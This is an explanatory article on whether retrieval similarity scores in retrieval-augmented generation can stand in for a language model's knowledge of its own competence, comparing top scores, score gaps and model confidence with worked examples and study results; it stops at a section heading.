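# Retrieval similarity scores and a language model's knowledge of its own competence

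## What would a retrieval score have to do to replace self-knowledge?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question with passages from a search in view. Without them, it can draw only on its parameters, the numbers fixed by training, which hold nothing from a company's private files or from events after training ended. Where the parameters fall short, the model often produces a plausible but false answer, which researchers call a hallucination. Supplying documents helps with each of these problems.

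The search component of a RAG system, the retriever, scores passages by how closely they resemble the question. After the system answers, a program can also compute how closely the answer resembles the retrieved text, or count how many of its claims have a citation. These scores take little computation and are available for every answer, so it is natural to read them as a sign of how far to trust it.

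When retrieval scores are read as measures of certainty, they take the place of self-knowledge, which is information a model has about whether it, in particular, can answer a question correctly. A system with good self-knowledge could decline questions it would get wrong, or search only when the model's memory was not enough. Some designs already use retrieval scores this way. *I Don't Know* (2026) presents a RAG system that passes relevance scores to the model as measures of certainty. One score compares the question with the retrieved text, and another compares that text with the answer. According to the system's instructions, a low value for the second score means low certainty that the answer is factually correct. Whether that inference is sound depends on what each score is calculated from.

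### One question from start to finish

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, use the question of what year *The Magic Flute* had its premiere. Before anyone asks it, the system cuts its document collection into short passages of perhaps 100 tokens each, a token being a word or a piece of one. An encoder, itself a language model, turns each passage into an embedding: a list of numbers that represents the text, made so that texts with similar meaning get similar lists. The question goes through an encoder too, and the retriever compares its embedding with the stored ones. The usual comparison is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, **q** for the question and **d** for the passage:

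$$\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{d})=\frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{|\mathbf{q}|\,|\mathbf{d}|}$$

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the product of their vector lengths makes the result depend only on direction. For example, the toy embeddings (1, 2) and (2, 1) have a cosine of 4/5, or .8. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but the arithmetic is the same. This cosine is the similarity score of the question and the passage. The retriever sorts the passages by similarity score, and the highest value for a question is the question's top score.

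Researchers have already used the top retrieval score to measure how much outside knowledge is available. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) computed it for 1,000 questions against short extracts from Wikipedia, assigned 0 to the 320 questions for which retrieval failed, and classed the resulting measure as conceptually distinct from the model's confidence.

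The encoder processes the question and the passage separately, so passage embeddings can be stored before a question arrives, which makes it practical to search a large collection. Jurafsky and Martin point out that this reduces accuracy, because the encoder never processes the words of the question and the passage together. The scale of the score is also arbitrary. Hugging Face's page for the embedding model *E5-large* warns that its cosines fall between about .7 and 1.0 because of a setting used in training, and that only the relative order of the scores matters. A score of .8 from that model is therefore fairly low, and it does not mean an 80 percent probability. This does no harm in search, where the retriever only has to rank the passages for one question. A substitute for confidence has to rank different questions, and a good ranking of passages does not guarantee a good ranking of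 questions.

The system then places the best few passages in a prompt with the question. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints a typical template, which tells the model to use only the supplied text, say so if the text does not contain enough information, and cite its sources by document number. The model answers "1791" and cites a passage.

Two more scores can be computed once the model has answered. Answer-source similarity is the cosine between the embedding of the answer and the embedding of the retrieved text. *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA* (2026) uses it as a proxy for grounding, on the reasoning that an answer that restates its passage will lie close to it. Citation coverage is the share of the answer's claims that carry a citation. The answer "1791" with a citation scores one out of one, but so would "1790" with the same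 citation, so a stricter version counts only the citations that support their claims. If the passage itself had the wrong year, an answer that copied the error would still get full marks, even on the strict count, because none of these calculations uses the true date of the premiere.

### The signals that come from the model

The alternative is to take a measurement from the model that writes the answer. There are several ways to do this, and their results do not always agree.

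A language model writes one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026), in *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, summarise these probabilities as answer perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens. If the answer were the single token "1791", written with probability .8, its perplexity would be 1/.8, or 1.25; at probability .2 it would be 5. But perplexity mixes doubt about the fact with doubt about the wording. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, avoid this by showing a model a question and an answer, asking whether the answer is correct, and taking the probability of the single token "yes".

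Stated confidence is simpler to measure because researchers can ask the model for a number. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) had 33 models answer multiple-choice questions and give a confidence rating from 0 to 100. This works even for commercial models whose internal probabilities are unavailable, although the ratings tend to cluster near the top of the scale.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes on the way to its output. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) fed a model a question, recorded the activations at the question's last token, and trained a logistic regression to predict from them whether the model's answer would be correct. Such a probe can give its estimate before the model starts to answer.

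"Model confidence" is the common name for all three kinds of reading. The term is looser than "self-knowledge" because much of a reading's accuracy may come from detecting that the question would be hard for any model.

### Competence with documents and without

In a RAG system, "will the model be right?" has two meanings. Jurafsky and Martin use the vocabulary of school exams: a model answers closed-book when it has no documents and open-book when it has some. Tian and colleagues write *a*₀ for the closed-book answer and *a*ₖ for the answer with the top *k* passages. With *P* as the grade of an answer, the usefulness of the passages is

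$$U = P(a_k) - P(a_0)$$

*U* can be negative. In one of their examples, the model was asked who has won the most NBA MVP awards and correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar with no passage in the prompt. It no longer gave the correct answer when the prompt included a relevant passage that said the player had won the award a record six times but left out his name.

Such cases are common enough to matter. Moskvoretskii, Marina and colleagues, in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 500 questions from each of six datasets, once without documents and once with documents for every question. Accuracy rose from .176 to .312 on SQuAD, which has questions about Wikipedia articles, but fell from .636 to .610 on TriviaQA, which has quiz questions. An ideal system that searched only when searching would help would have scored .736 on TriviaQA. By subtraction,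 the documents corrected the model's answers to 10 percent of the questions and spoiled its answers to nearly 13 percent.

Different signals may therefore predict different quantities. A probe run on the question before any search might predict *a*₀. Token probabilities computed with the passages in the prompt correspond to *a*ₖ. The top retrieval score comes from the passages, so at first sight it looks more like an estimate of *U*. Moskvoretskii and colleagues define self-knowledge strictly by the closed-book answer, so a signal that scores well in their tests may still be poor at predicting which questions the full system will answer correctly.

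Even a single signal from a single model varies in reliability when the documents change. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, drew 16 answers per question and used the agreement among them as confidence. They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where lower is better. On one English test set, the score was .127 without documents, .192 with ten irrelevant passages, and .026 when one of the ten passages was helpful.

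### Six invented questions

The six questions below, and all their numbers, are invented to illustrate what "tracking" means. Each has the retriever's top score, the model's stated confidence, and the outcome of the open-book answer.

| Question | Top score | Model confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | .86 | .40 | wrong |
| B | .84 | .90 | right |
| C | .81 | .65 | wrong |
| D | .79 | .70 | right |
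| E | .74 | .60 | right |
| F | .70 | .30 | wrong |

One way to judge the two columns is by calibration, which is how closely the stated probability of being right matches the actual frequency. The standard summary is expected calibration error (ECE). *Rescaling confidence* (2026) gives the usual method, which is to sort the *N* answers into bins by confidence and, in each bin *b* of *n*ᵦ answers, compare the average confidence with the share that were right.

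$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

We can use two bins, one for values below .5 and one for values of .5 and above. The model's confidence puts A and F in the lower bin, with an average of .35 and no right answers. The other four average .71, and three of them are right, so the weighted error is about .14. All six top retrieval scores fall in the upper bin, where they average .79 and half the answers are right, so the error is .29.

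The top score has the worse ECE, but subtracting .29 from every score lowers it to about .05, well below that of the model's confidence. The subtraction doesn't make the scores any better at separating right answers from wrong ones, because it leaves their order unchanged. Question A, which the system got wrong, still has the highest score of the six. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) give the most extreme case in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. If a model is right 60 percent of the time, a signal that is .6 for every answer is perfectly calibrated but is no help in distinguishing one answer from another. Xiao and colleagues found the same separation in real measurements when they adjusted the outputs of a trained predictor of Gemma 3 27B's correctness to fit a small sample of past results. The predictor's ECE fell from .029 to .016, but its ability to separate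 right answers from wrong ones did not change.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures that power. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one; .5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The example has three right answers and three wrong ones, which makes nine pairs. By top score, B ranks above C and F but below A, while D and E rank above only F. Four of the nine pairs are therefore in the right order, which gives an AUROC of .44, slightly worse than chance. By model confidence, only E and C are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 8/9, or .89. Subtracting a constant from the scores changes neither figure, because AUROC depends only on their order, as *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) notes. The arbitrary scale of embedding cosines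 therefore doesn't count against the top score when AUROC is the test.

In practice, someone has to decide which questions the system answers and which it declines. The answer rate is the share it answers. At an answer rate of 100 percent, the invented system is right half the time whichever signal it has. Suppose it answers only the three highest-ranked questions. By top score these are A, B and C, and one of the three is right, so declining half the questions has made the remaining answers *less* reliable. By confidence they are B, D and C, and two are right. Answering only B and D would bring accuracy to 100 percent, but the system would decline E, which it would have got right.

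With the signals now available, a model can avoid most of its errors only by withholding many right answers. Yona and colleagues find that AUROC for real factual questions mostly lies between .70 and .85, whatever the model and method. They simulated a well-calibrated model that errs on 25 percent of questions and has an AUROC of .71. Reducing its errors to 5 percent meant discarding 52 percent of its right answers. At an AUROC of .85 the loss was still about 28 percent, and it became negligible only from about .95. A retrieval score therefore need not be perfect to compete with model confidence, which is itself far from perfect.

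### Three requirements

To replace self-knowledge, a retrieval score must first separate right answers from wrong ones. It needs an AUROC clearly above .5 on the answers the system actually gives, preferably in the range that signals from the model reach.

It must also keep doing so on new kinds of question. Users ask about topics other than those on which a developer set the threshold, and a signal that works in one field can stop working in another without any visible change in its values. Model confidence also has this problem. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) measured the AUROC of a model's highest answer probability on three multiple-choice exams. It was .78 on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, .82 on the broader MMLU-Pro, and .46 on MedXpertQA, which is meant to test more advanced medical expertise. On MedXpertQA, always searching gave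 27.0 percent accuracy, 9.6 points more than the best strategy that used confidence to decide when to search. Cacioli found overall AUROCs for stated confidence from .498 to .806 across 33 models, and large differences between subjects for some models. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached .889 on applied and professional subjects but .485 on natural science, a gap that its overall figure of .712 does not show. (That run was incomplete, and Cacioli treats the profiles of single models as exploratory, but the two confidence intervals are far apart.) This requirement is fair to retrieval scores only if it also applies to model confidence.

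Finally, the score would have to change when the answering model changes, because self-knowledge concerns a particular model. If a stronger model replaces a weaker one, the set of questions it can answer changes, so the measure must change too.

A question-passage score cannot meet this requirement because it does not depend on the model that writes the answer. This follows from the score's definition, without any experiment. The top score is the largest cosine between the embedding of the question and the embedding of any passage in the collection, so it depends only on the question, the collection and the encoder. If those are fixed, the score is the same for a model with a billion parameters and for the best model in the world.

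The consequences are clearest on questions that one model gets right and another gets wrong. Each of these questions has the same score for both models but opposite outcomes, so if the score's AUROC on this set is .6 for one model, it is exactly .4 for the other. If a second model got A, C and F right among the six invented questions and the rest wrong, the top scores would stay the same, but their AUROC would change from 4/9 to 5/9. Pooled over both models, the AUROC is exactly one half, whatever the scores are.

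Ashuach and colleagues compared three models of similar size and found that, on average, any two were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of factual questions. On those questions, a score that doesn't depend on which model is answering can do well by tracking what is hard for models in general. So a good AUROC for the top retrieval score, measured on one model, would satisfy the first requirement but would not address the third.

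The argument assumes that the question reaches the retriever unchanged. In what Jurafsky and Martin call agent-based RAG, the system decides when to search and in which collection. If the answering model makes that decision or writes the search query, its abilities can affect the retrieval score. The argument also does not cover answer-source similarity or citation coverage, which depend on the answer and so will usually change when another model writes it. But a random number would change too, so these scores must also follow the model's competence, and only testing can show whether they do.

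Another fair objection is that a company that runs one model, and has no plans to replace it, may not care about the third requirement. It wants a forecast of errors, and a score can forecast errors without containing any information about the model. Tian and colleagues tested this for the top score on 3,610 questions that people had typed into Google. Its rank correlation with the quality of the open-book answer, on a scale where 0 is no relation and 1 a perfect one, was .16, .22 or .23, depending on the retriever. Its correlation with *U*, the gain from the documents, was lower, between .13 and .16. All these correlations are positive but weak. The best forecasts in the study combined retriever scores with perplexity and measures of document quality.

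There is better evidence for model-blind forecasting in general. In *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025) tried to decide when a search is worthwhile without first running the answering model, using 27 features such as the type of question and the number of Wikipedia page views for the people and places in it. On each of six datasets, at least one group of features roughly matched the methods that rely on the model's uncertainty. Six of the seven groups are model-blind, while the other stores a language model's earlier ratings of how well it knows each entity. The group closest to a retrieval score, the estimated relevance of the passages, did little by itself. A classifier using only this group chose to search almost every time on all six datasets. The group contributed more when combined with the other features, mainly on questions that take several steps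 of reasoning.

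## Does a high similarity score mean that the search succeeded?

Despite these weak results, many systems use similarity scores to decide when not to answer. LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular toolkits for building RAG systems, let developers set a threshold and give the model only the passages that score above it. If no passage does, the system can decline to answer. In *The Magnitude Mirage*, Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026) point out that this practice treats scores as comparable across questions, so that a score of .8 is taken as an equally good sign whatever the user asked.

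The threshold only has to separate searches that found a relevant passage from searches that did not. This is easier than predicting a right answer, which also depends on what the model does with the passage.

Even so, a threshold that works is hard to find. In *Structural Limits of Guardrail Optimization in Resource-Constrained RAG*, Mohammadian and Nemati built a small system over the seven Harry Potter novels. They tested it on 100 questions about the books, 50 on unrelated subjects such as geography, and 25 "adjacent" questions that the novels can't be used to answer, such as ones about the actors in the films. Over eight rounds of tuning, the share of book questions that passed the threshold rose from 38 to 82 percent, but the share of unsupported questions that the system blocked fell from 94.7 to 65.3 percent. (The last two figures fit a total of 75 questions, so they seem to include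 the adjacent ones.) Changing the prompt did little for the adjacent questions either, and the system still answered 56 to 64 percent of them. This is weak evidence by itself, because the language models were tiny and the pass rate once changed between two versions for a reason the researchers could not trace. But the adjacent questions show the difficulty well, because a question about a film actor is close in meaning to the text of the novels even though they don't contain the answer.

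### What a retriever learns to reward

Most embedding models learn from pairs of a question and a relevant passage. In contrastive training, the program compares the relevant passage with a set of other passages, usually taken from the same batch of examples, and adjusts the encoder until the relevant one has the higher cosine. Rossi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Relevance Filtering for Embedding-based Retrieval*, a study from Walmart, give the quantity that training minimises for a question *q*, its relevant passage *p*⁺ and the other passages *p*ⱼ:

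$$\mathrm{loss}=-\log\frac{e^{\cos(q,p^{+})/\tau}}{e^{\cos(q,p^{+})/\tau}+\sum_{j}e^{\cos(q,p_j)/\tau}}$$

The constant τ, called the temperature, sets how much a given difference in cosine affects the loss. Suppose τ is .1 and there is only one other passage. If the relevant passage has a cosine of .80 and the other .60, the fraction is .88 and the loss is about .13. The loss is the same if the cosines are .60 and .40, because adding a constant to every cosine for a question multiplies each term in the fraction by the same factor, which cancels. The loss therefore depends on the differences between the scores for one question, not on their level, so a relevant passage may well score .80 for one question and .60 for another.

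One encoder handles all the questions, so its cosine scores carry some information from one question to the next. Rossi and colleagues therefore go slightly too far in concluding that cosines cannot be compared across questions. In their test on Walmart product searches, half of the retrieved products were relevant before any filtering. A fixed threshold on the raw cosine, set to keep 95 percent of the relevant products, raised that share to 57 percent. A correction fitted to each query raised it to 64 percent.

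The raw threshold did worse on MS MARCO, a public set of questions from Bing users, where most questions have a single relevant passage. From 1,000 retrieved passages per question, it often kept either all of them or none. One user asked "how much does right at home pay", meaning the employer Right at Home. Only the first of the top ten passages was relevant. Others gave the average salary for working from home and the notional salary of a stay-at-home parent. The raw threshold kept 366 passages for this question, while the corrected score kept eight, including the relevant one. The correction uses a small network that takes the question's embedding as input and produces the parameters of a curve that converts cosines into relevance scores. Each new dataset needs its own training examples, labelled for relevance.

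On MS MARCO, dividing each score by the question's top score achieved a good part of the fitted correction's benefit without any training. At the setting that kept 95 percent of the relevant passages, the raw threshold removed 65 percent of all passages, the divided scores removed 79 percent, and the fitted correction removed 85 percent. A passage's score relative to the others evidently contains information that its raw score lacks. But this adjustment is useless for deciding when to abstain, because it gives the top passage a score of 1 for every question.

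Besides their uncertain level, the scores have a problem with what they measure. The competing passages in a batch mostly belong to other questions, so an encoder can usually pick out the relevant passage by subject alone and has little need to check a date or a "not". Suppose someone asks who sang Papageno in *The Magic Flute* at Salzburg before 1950. A passage on the 1991 cast matches the opera, the role and the festival, and would probably get a high cosine. Only the year is wrong, but that makes the passage useless for answering the question. Holdcroft and colleagues named their paper after this effect, in which a large score suggests confidence even when the passage breaks a condition in the question.

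### Using the rest of the list

Researchers in information retrieval have worked for more than two decades on query performance prediction, or estimating how well a search went without asking a person to judge the results. Many of their methods use the whole list of scores. The usual reasoning is that a relevant passage stands out from the rest of the collection, whereas a failed search returns many passages about equally close to the question.

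Holdcroft and colleagues tested six such measures, of which three matter most here. With the scores in descending order, *s*₁ to *s*ₖ, they are:

$$\text{top score}=s_1$$

$$\text{score gap}=s_1-s_k$$

$$\text{score-times-spread}=s_1\times\sigma(s_1,\dots,s_k)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation, the typical distance of the scores from their average. The following two lists of five scores are invented.

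| Scores | Top score | Score gap | Spread (σ) | Score-times-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .85, .84, .84, .83, .82 | .85 | .03 | .010 | .009 |
| .85, .70, .68, .66, .65 | .85 | .20 | .073 | .062 |

Both searches pass a threshold of .8 on the top score. The same threshold sends the model all five passages from the first list but only one from the second. Only the second search would pass a threshold of .1 on the score gap. The gap is a difference between two scores for the same question, so adding a constant to every score in the list doesn't change it. Contrastive training leaves that constant undetermined, which may be a large part of why the gap works better than the top score.

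The gap could mislead, because a question with many good passages would also have a flat list of scores, while one irrelevant passage with the right keywords could stand out sharply. Chifu, Déjean and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Limitations of Query Performance Prediction*, even describe a standard spread measure as if similar scores were a sign of success. Their own measurements mostly favour the usual view that a wider spread is the better sign. On a collection of news and government documents, a wider spread went with better results (a correlation of .35). Measuring the gap over a long list also reduces the problem of questions with many good passages. The questions in the study by Holdcroft and colleagues have between one and five relevant documents on average, so the 25th score usually belongs to a background passage even when the first few passages are all good.

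### Twenty-eight datasets

Holdcroft and colleagues ran 11 retrievers on 28 datasets in three groups. The semantic group has four datasets from the BEIR collection, including scientific claims and questions about finance. In this group, closeness of meaning is usually enough to find the relevant document. The temporal group has 12 datasets from TEMPO, whose questions depend on explicit or implied times. The logical group has 12 from BRIGHT, which range from biology to programming problems and mathematical theorems, and where the relevant document may share a principle with the question but few of its words.

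A search counted as a success if at least one relevant document appeared in the top *k*, and the main results use *k* = 25. The researchers then calculated the AUROC of each measure separately in each dataset and averaged the results. AUROC here is the chance that a successful search has a higher value on the measure than a failed one. The test did not use a language model. The table gives the average over the 11 retrievers, with the values for the lowest and highest retrievers in brackets.

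| Group | Top score | Score gap | Score-times-spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | .689 (.583–.754) | .748 (.626–.805) | .757 (.650–.810) |
| Temporal | .584 (.472–.649) | .662 (.526–.709) | .669 (.510–.720) |
| Logical | .552 (.520–.611) | .622 (.605–.653) | .619 (.590–.650) |

The top score is a usable signal for some retrievers on semantic questions, but on logical questions its results range from .520 to .611, too close to chance to use for deciding when to answer. The score gap is better in every group. The largest improvement on a single dataset was on one of the theorem collections, where using the gap instead of the top score raised the average from .523 to .770. In biology, the top score was below chance at .452, while the gap reached .629.

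The averages suggest that questions that need reasoning weaken both signals by similar amounts, and that the top score reaches chance sooner because it starts lower. The score gap also loses much of its power on these questions, falling from .748 to .622. Its lead over the top score is nearly constant, at .059 on semantic questions, .078 on temporal ones and .071 on logical ones. The paper presents the result as a failure of the top score on questions that need reasoning, which is a stronger claim than these averages support.

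The explanation from training is also incomplete. Three of the 11 retrievers (Diver, RaDeR and ReasonIR) were designed for searches that need reasoning, yet their top scores did no better on the logical group, at .543, .560 and .520. Better training for ranking evidently does not make scores comparable from one question to the next. BM25 scores a document by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. Its top score was the best of all on logical questions, at .611, and the worst on temporal ones, at .472. Contrastive training cannot explain the poor temporal result, because BM25 uses neither embeddings nor contrastive training.

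BM25 is also the main exception to the score gap's advantage. On semantic questions, its top score (.701), the gap (.695) and score-times-spread (.700) were effectively tied. On logical questions, the gap led by only .011. The choice of measure mattered a lot on temporal questions, where the gap reached only .526 but the spread divided by the average score reached .602. For the embedding retrievers, the different measures of spread usually gave similar results, so the important step was to stop relying on the top score alone.

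When results are averaged over retrievers, the top score outperformed the gap on five of the 28 datasets. On four of these, the difference was below .015. On the fifth, a set of questions on quantitative finance, the result was .615 for the top score and .560 for the gap. Holdcroft and colleagues attribute this to lists in which one document stood out even when the search had failed, as the objection to the gap would predict.

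The lenient definition of success does not explain the result. It counts a relevant document in 25th place, which is no use to a system that gives the model only five, but the researchers also repeated the test with shorter lists. At *k* = 5, the top score ranged from .536 to .598 on logical questions and the gap from .583 to .663.

### From the search to the answer

Holdcroft and colleagues tested whether better forecasts of search success lead to better answers, using 1,384 questions from the logical group. For each retriever, they gave the top five documents to Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, with step-by-step reasoning turned off and an instruction not to refuse. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then judged each answer against the documents known to be relevant. The researchers ranked the questions by top score or by score gap and calculated answer accuracy at different answer rates.

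| Answer rate | Accuracy by top score | Accuracy by score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.8% | 74.1% |
| 25% | 65.6% | 71.0% |
| 50% | 64.5% | 68.8% |
| 100% | 63.5% | 63.5% |

A system that used the top similarity score to decide which questions to answer, and declined nine in ten, would be only 2.3 points more accurate than one that answered everything. Using the score gap instead gains 10.6 points at the same answer rate and requires no extra computation, because the retriever has already produced the scores.

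That gain means losing most of the correct answers. Out of 100 questions, the system with no abstention answers 63 or 64 correctly, while the one that answers only the ten with the largest gaps gets about seven right. At an answer rate of 50 percent, selecting questions by the gap gives about 34 right answers and 16 wrong ones, compared with about 32 and 18 if half the questions were declined at random. So the gap does help, but it prevents only two or three more wrong answers per 100 questions than declining at random.

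The AUROC for final answers suggests the same. Averaged over retrievers, it was .513 for the top score and .573 for the gap, and no retriever exceeded .603 on either measure. Yona and colleagues put the usual range for signals on factual questions at .70 to .85. The comparison is rough because the questions differ, but the gap's average AUROC is well below that range.

One retriever, which the paper calls Qwen2, was an extreme case that the average does not show. With this retriever, 65.8 percent of all answers were right. The figure was 39.1 percent (54 of 138) among the tenth of questions with the highest top scores, and 76.8 percent (106 of 138) among the tenth with the largest gaps. The AUROC of its top score was .429 (95 percent confidence interval .398 to .459), so answers with higher scores were slightly more likely to be wrong. A developer who set a strict threshold on the top score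 would have kept many of the worst answers and declined many of the better ones. Two other retrievers, Nomic and Contriever, also had AUROCs below .5, but their confidence intervals include .5, the level of chance.

When the system answered a tenth of the questions, its accuracy with RaDeR was 72.5 percent if it chose them by top score and 66.7 percent if it chose them by score gap. With BM25, the two methods were again nearly tied, at 75.4 and 74.6 percent. Each comparison covered 138 questions, so each percentage has a margin of error of seven or eight points, and the smaller differences for single retrievers may be due to chance.

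### How far to trust the result

The paper's account of this test is inconsistent. The text gives 11 retrievers and 19,376 pairs of a question and a retriever, but 11 retrievers and 1,384 questions would make 15,224 pairs. The stated total fits 14 retrievers, which is the number listed in the detailed results. Three of these, Instructor-XL, Nomic and Qwen2, are missing from the main results on search success. The paper's most dramatic case comes from one of the three, so the main results don't show how well that retriever's scores predict whether its searches succeed. Without Qwen2, the averages at an answer rate of 10 percent become 67.9 percent for the top score and 73.9 percent for the gap. The gap's lead shrinks from 8.3 points to 6.0, so the conclusion still holds, but more than a quarter of the original lead comes from Qwen2.

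The 19,376 pairs are also weaker evidence than they appear, because the same 1,384 questions recur with every retriever. One model wrote all the answers and another judged them, so other models or ways of judging might give different results, as Holdcroft and colleagues acknowledge. The two models came from different companies, which reduces the risk that the judge favoured its own style.

Another problem is that the researchers ranked all 1,384 questions together when they tested the final answers, although the subjects range from biology to programming. In the test of search success, they had calculated AUROC within each dataset. If programming problems tend to have high similarity scores and Qwen2 answers them with low accuracy, then ranking by top score would select programming problems, and the accuracy of 39.1 percent would mainly reflect how hard those problems are. Some of the gap's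 success could have a similar cause. The researchers broke down the published results by retriever and not by subject, so readers can't check this. Mixing subjects may not matter much to a company with one general search box, but it does matter to anyone who hopes to separate good answers from bad ones within a single field.

The choice of retriever also had little effect on the answers. Without abstention, accuracy was between 59.9 and 65.8 percent for all 14 retrievers, even though they include both simple word matching and models built for reasoning. Qwen3.6-27B may have answered many of these questions largely from memory. If so, no measure of the search could have predicted well whether those answers were correct.

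### Tests by other researchers

Tian and colleagues ran the closest independent check, using questions typed into Google, and got the opposite result. In all three of their search set-ups, the top score predicted answer quality better than normalised query commitment (NQC), a standard measure of spread. With the embedding model E5, the rank correlation between NQC and answer quality was .12, about half that of the top score. When a neural model re-sorted the results of BM25, the correlation for NQC was −.13, so a wider spread went with slightly worse answers.

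By contrast, Holdcroft and colleagues found correlations of .37 for the top score and .50 for the gap when they tested E5 on their semantic group. They were predicting the quality of the search rather than the answer, which may explain part of the difference. The questions also differ. Most of those typed into Google ask for a simple fact from Wikipedia, and a high top score may be enough to show that Wikipedia covers the subject. Tian and colleagues used one dataset and one small model, so their result does not overturn the larger study, but it does show that replacing the top score with a measure of spread can make a forecast worse.

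Vlachou and Macdonald (2023), in *On Coherence-based Predictors for Dense Query Performance Prediction*, found that neither spread nor the top score was consistently better at predicting the quality of the first ten results. They tested two embedding retrievers on 43 web questions from one year of a public competition and 54 from the next. For the retriever ANCE, the correlation with quality was .46 for spread and .32 for the top score in the first set, but .08 for spread and .29 for the top score in the second. With so few questions, this reversal could be mostly noise. For the other retriever, TCT-ColBERT, the two measures were almost equal in both sets. Spread was the better predictor of the quality of the first 100 results in all four comparisons, but a RAG system rarely uses that many.

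Sources disagree somewhat on whether measures of spread suit neural search. *Can LLM Rerankers Predict Their Own Ranking Performance?* (2026) reports that predictors designed for word matching are less effective for neural rankers. Santra, Basuchowdhuri and Ganguly (2026) found more favorable results in *Breaking Flat*, where they averaged each of 13 predictors' results over eight search methods, most of them neural. NQC was among the best, ahead of predictors trained specifically for the task, but its correlation with the quality of the first ten results was only .27. They did not test the top score, and they used the same 97 questions as Vlachou and Macdonald.

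How well the predictors work varies most between collections. Chifu and colleagues tested predictors on four collections, with several search methods each. For BM25, the correlation between NQC and the quality of the results was .35 on news and government documents and .38 on government web pages, but .07 on a general web collection and −.01 on MS MARCO. Across all their measurements, the collection explained about 41 percent of the variation in how well the predictors worked, and the search method about 2 percent. However, they calculated the spread measures from BM25's scores even when predicting the success of a neural retriever, and they didn't test the common kind of retriever that gives each passage a single embedding. Their results for neural search are therefore little evidence about the score gap, but their BM25 results are a fair test of whether a spread measure that works on one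 collection will work on another.

Holdcroft and colleagues advise developers to use held-out questions to choose a threshold for the score gap that meets a target, such as a minimum accuracy. They did not test whether a threshold chosen on one dataset works on another, and the results from Chifu and colleagues are a reason to doubt that it does. A developer who adds a document collection would need new questions with known answers to check whether the gap still separates good searches from bad ones in that collection.

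## Does a relevant passage produce a right answer or only a more confident one?

A similarity score mainly measures whether a passage is on the topic of the question, not whether it contains an answer or whether that answer is correct. For the question about the premiere of *The Magic Flute*, a passage about the singers at the first performance is on topic but may not mention the year. A passage that gives the year as 1791 contains everything the model needs, but one that gives it as 1790 contains a false answer.

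On-topic text that lacks the answer can easily mislead a model. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) gives the example of a question about how much money Green Fields Co. raised in December 2018. The retrieved text had information about 2018 but nothing about fundraising. The system answered that the company had raised no funds that month, when it should have declined to answer.

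False passages are harder to study because researchers have to know which ones are false. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, made them by altering true ones. For a question about who sang "I'm gonna run away from you", the original passage is about the singer Tami Lynn, and Setiawan replaced her name with "Anne Archer". The passage is as fluent and relevant as before, and its similarity score would probably change very little, but it now supports a wrong answer.

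### A definition of sufficient context

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, gave sufficiency a precise definition. For a question *Q* and retrieved text *C*:

$$C\text{ is sufficient for }Q\iff\text{some answer }A'\text{ is plausible for }Q\text{, given }C$$

Suppose the question is which country Ali lives in, and the text is "Ali lives in Paris". The text is insufficient, even though it looks like an answer, because Ali could live in Paris, France, or Paris, Texas. With the added fact that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, the text becomes sufficient, because nobody can take a train from Texas to France. The text still doesn't name the country, so the definition allows some general knowledge and reasoning. But it does not allow a reader to invent connections, such as concluding that Bob was born in New York because his mother was.

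An answer is "plausible" if it is of the right kind and the text supports it, even if it is false. If Ali had in fact moved to Brussels, the two sentences about Paris would still be sufficient for the answer "France". Joren and colleagues left truth out deliberately, because a system has no answer key when a user asks a question. A system can therefore check sufficiency in use, but the passage about Anne Archer would pass even a perfect check.

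The definition doesn't mention the model that will write the answer either. Sufficiency, like the top retrieval score, is the same for a weak model and a strong one, so it cannot show what a particular model knows. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, treat this as an advantage, because a check that uses only the question and the passages still works when a company changes its model.

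Chen and colleagues also show that a passage can be relevant to a question without being sufficient to answer it. They used SQuAD 2.0, which includes human-written questions that cannot be answered from the accompanying passage. They tested a simple measure of relevance, the share of the question's words that appear in the passage. It scored .993 at separating answerable questions from unrelated ones, where .5 is chance, but only .573 at separating them from unanswerable questions written about the same passage. An embedding might do better than counting words, but contrastive training does little to teach it this distinction.

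Their checker, RINSE, combines three estimates: whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model that reads the passages together treats them as enough. On average across six datasets, it ranked sufficient evidence above insufficient evidence in 83.7 percent of pairs, compared with 72.1 percent for UPR, an existing method for scoring relevance.

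### How the models of 2024 handled insufficient text

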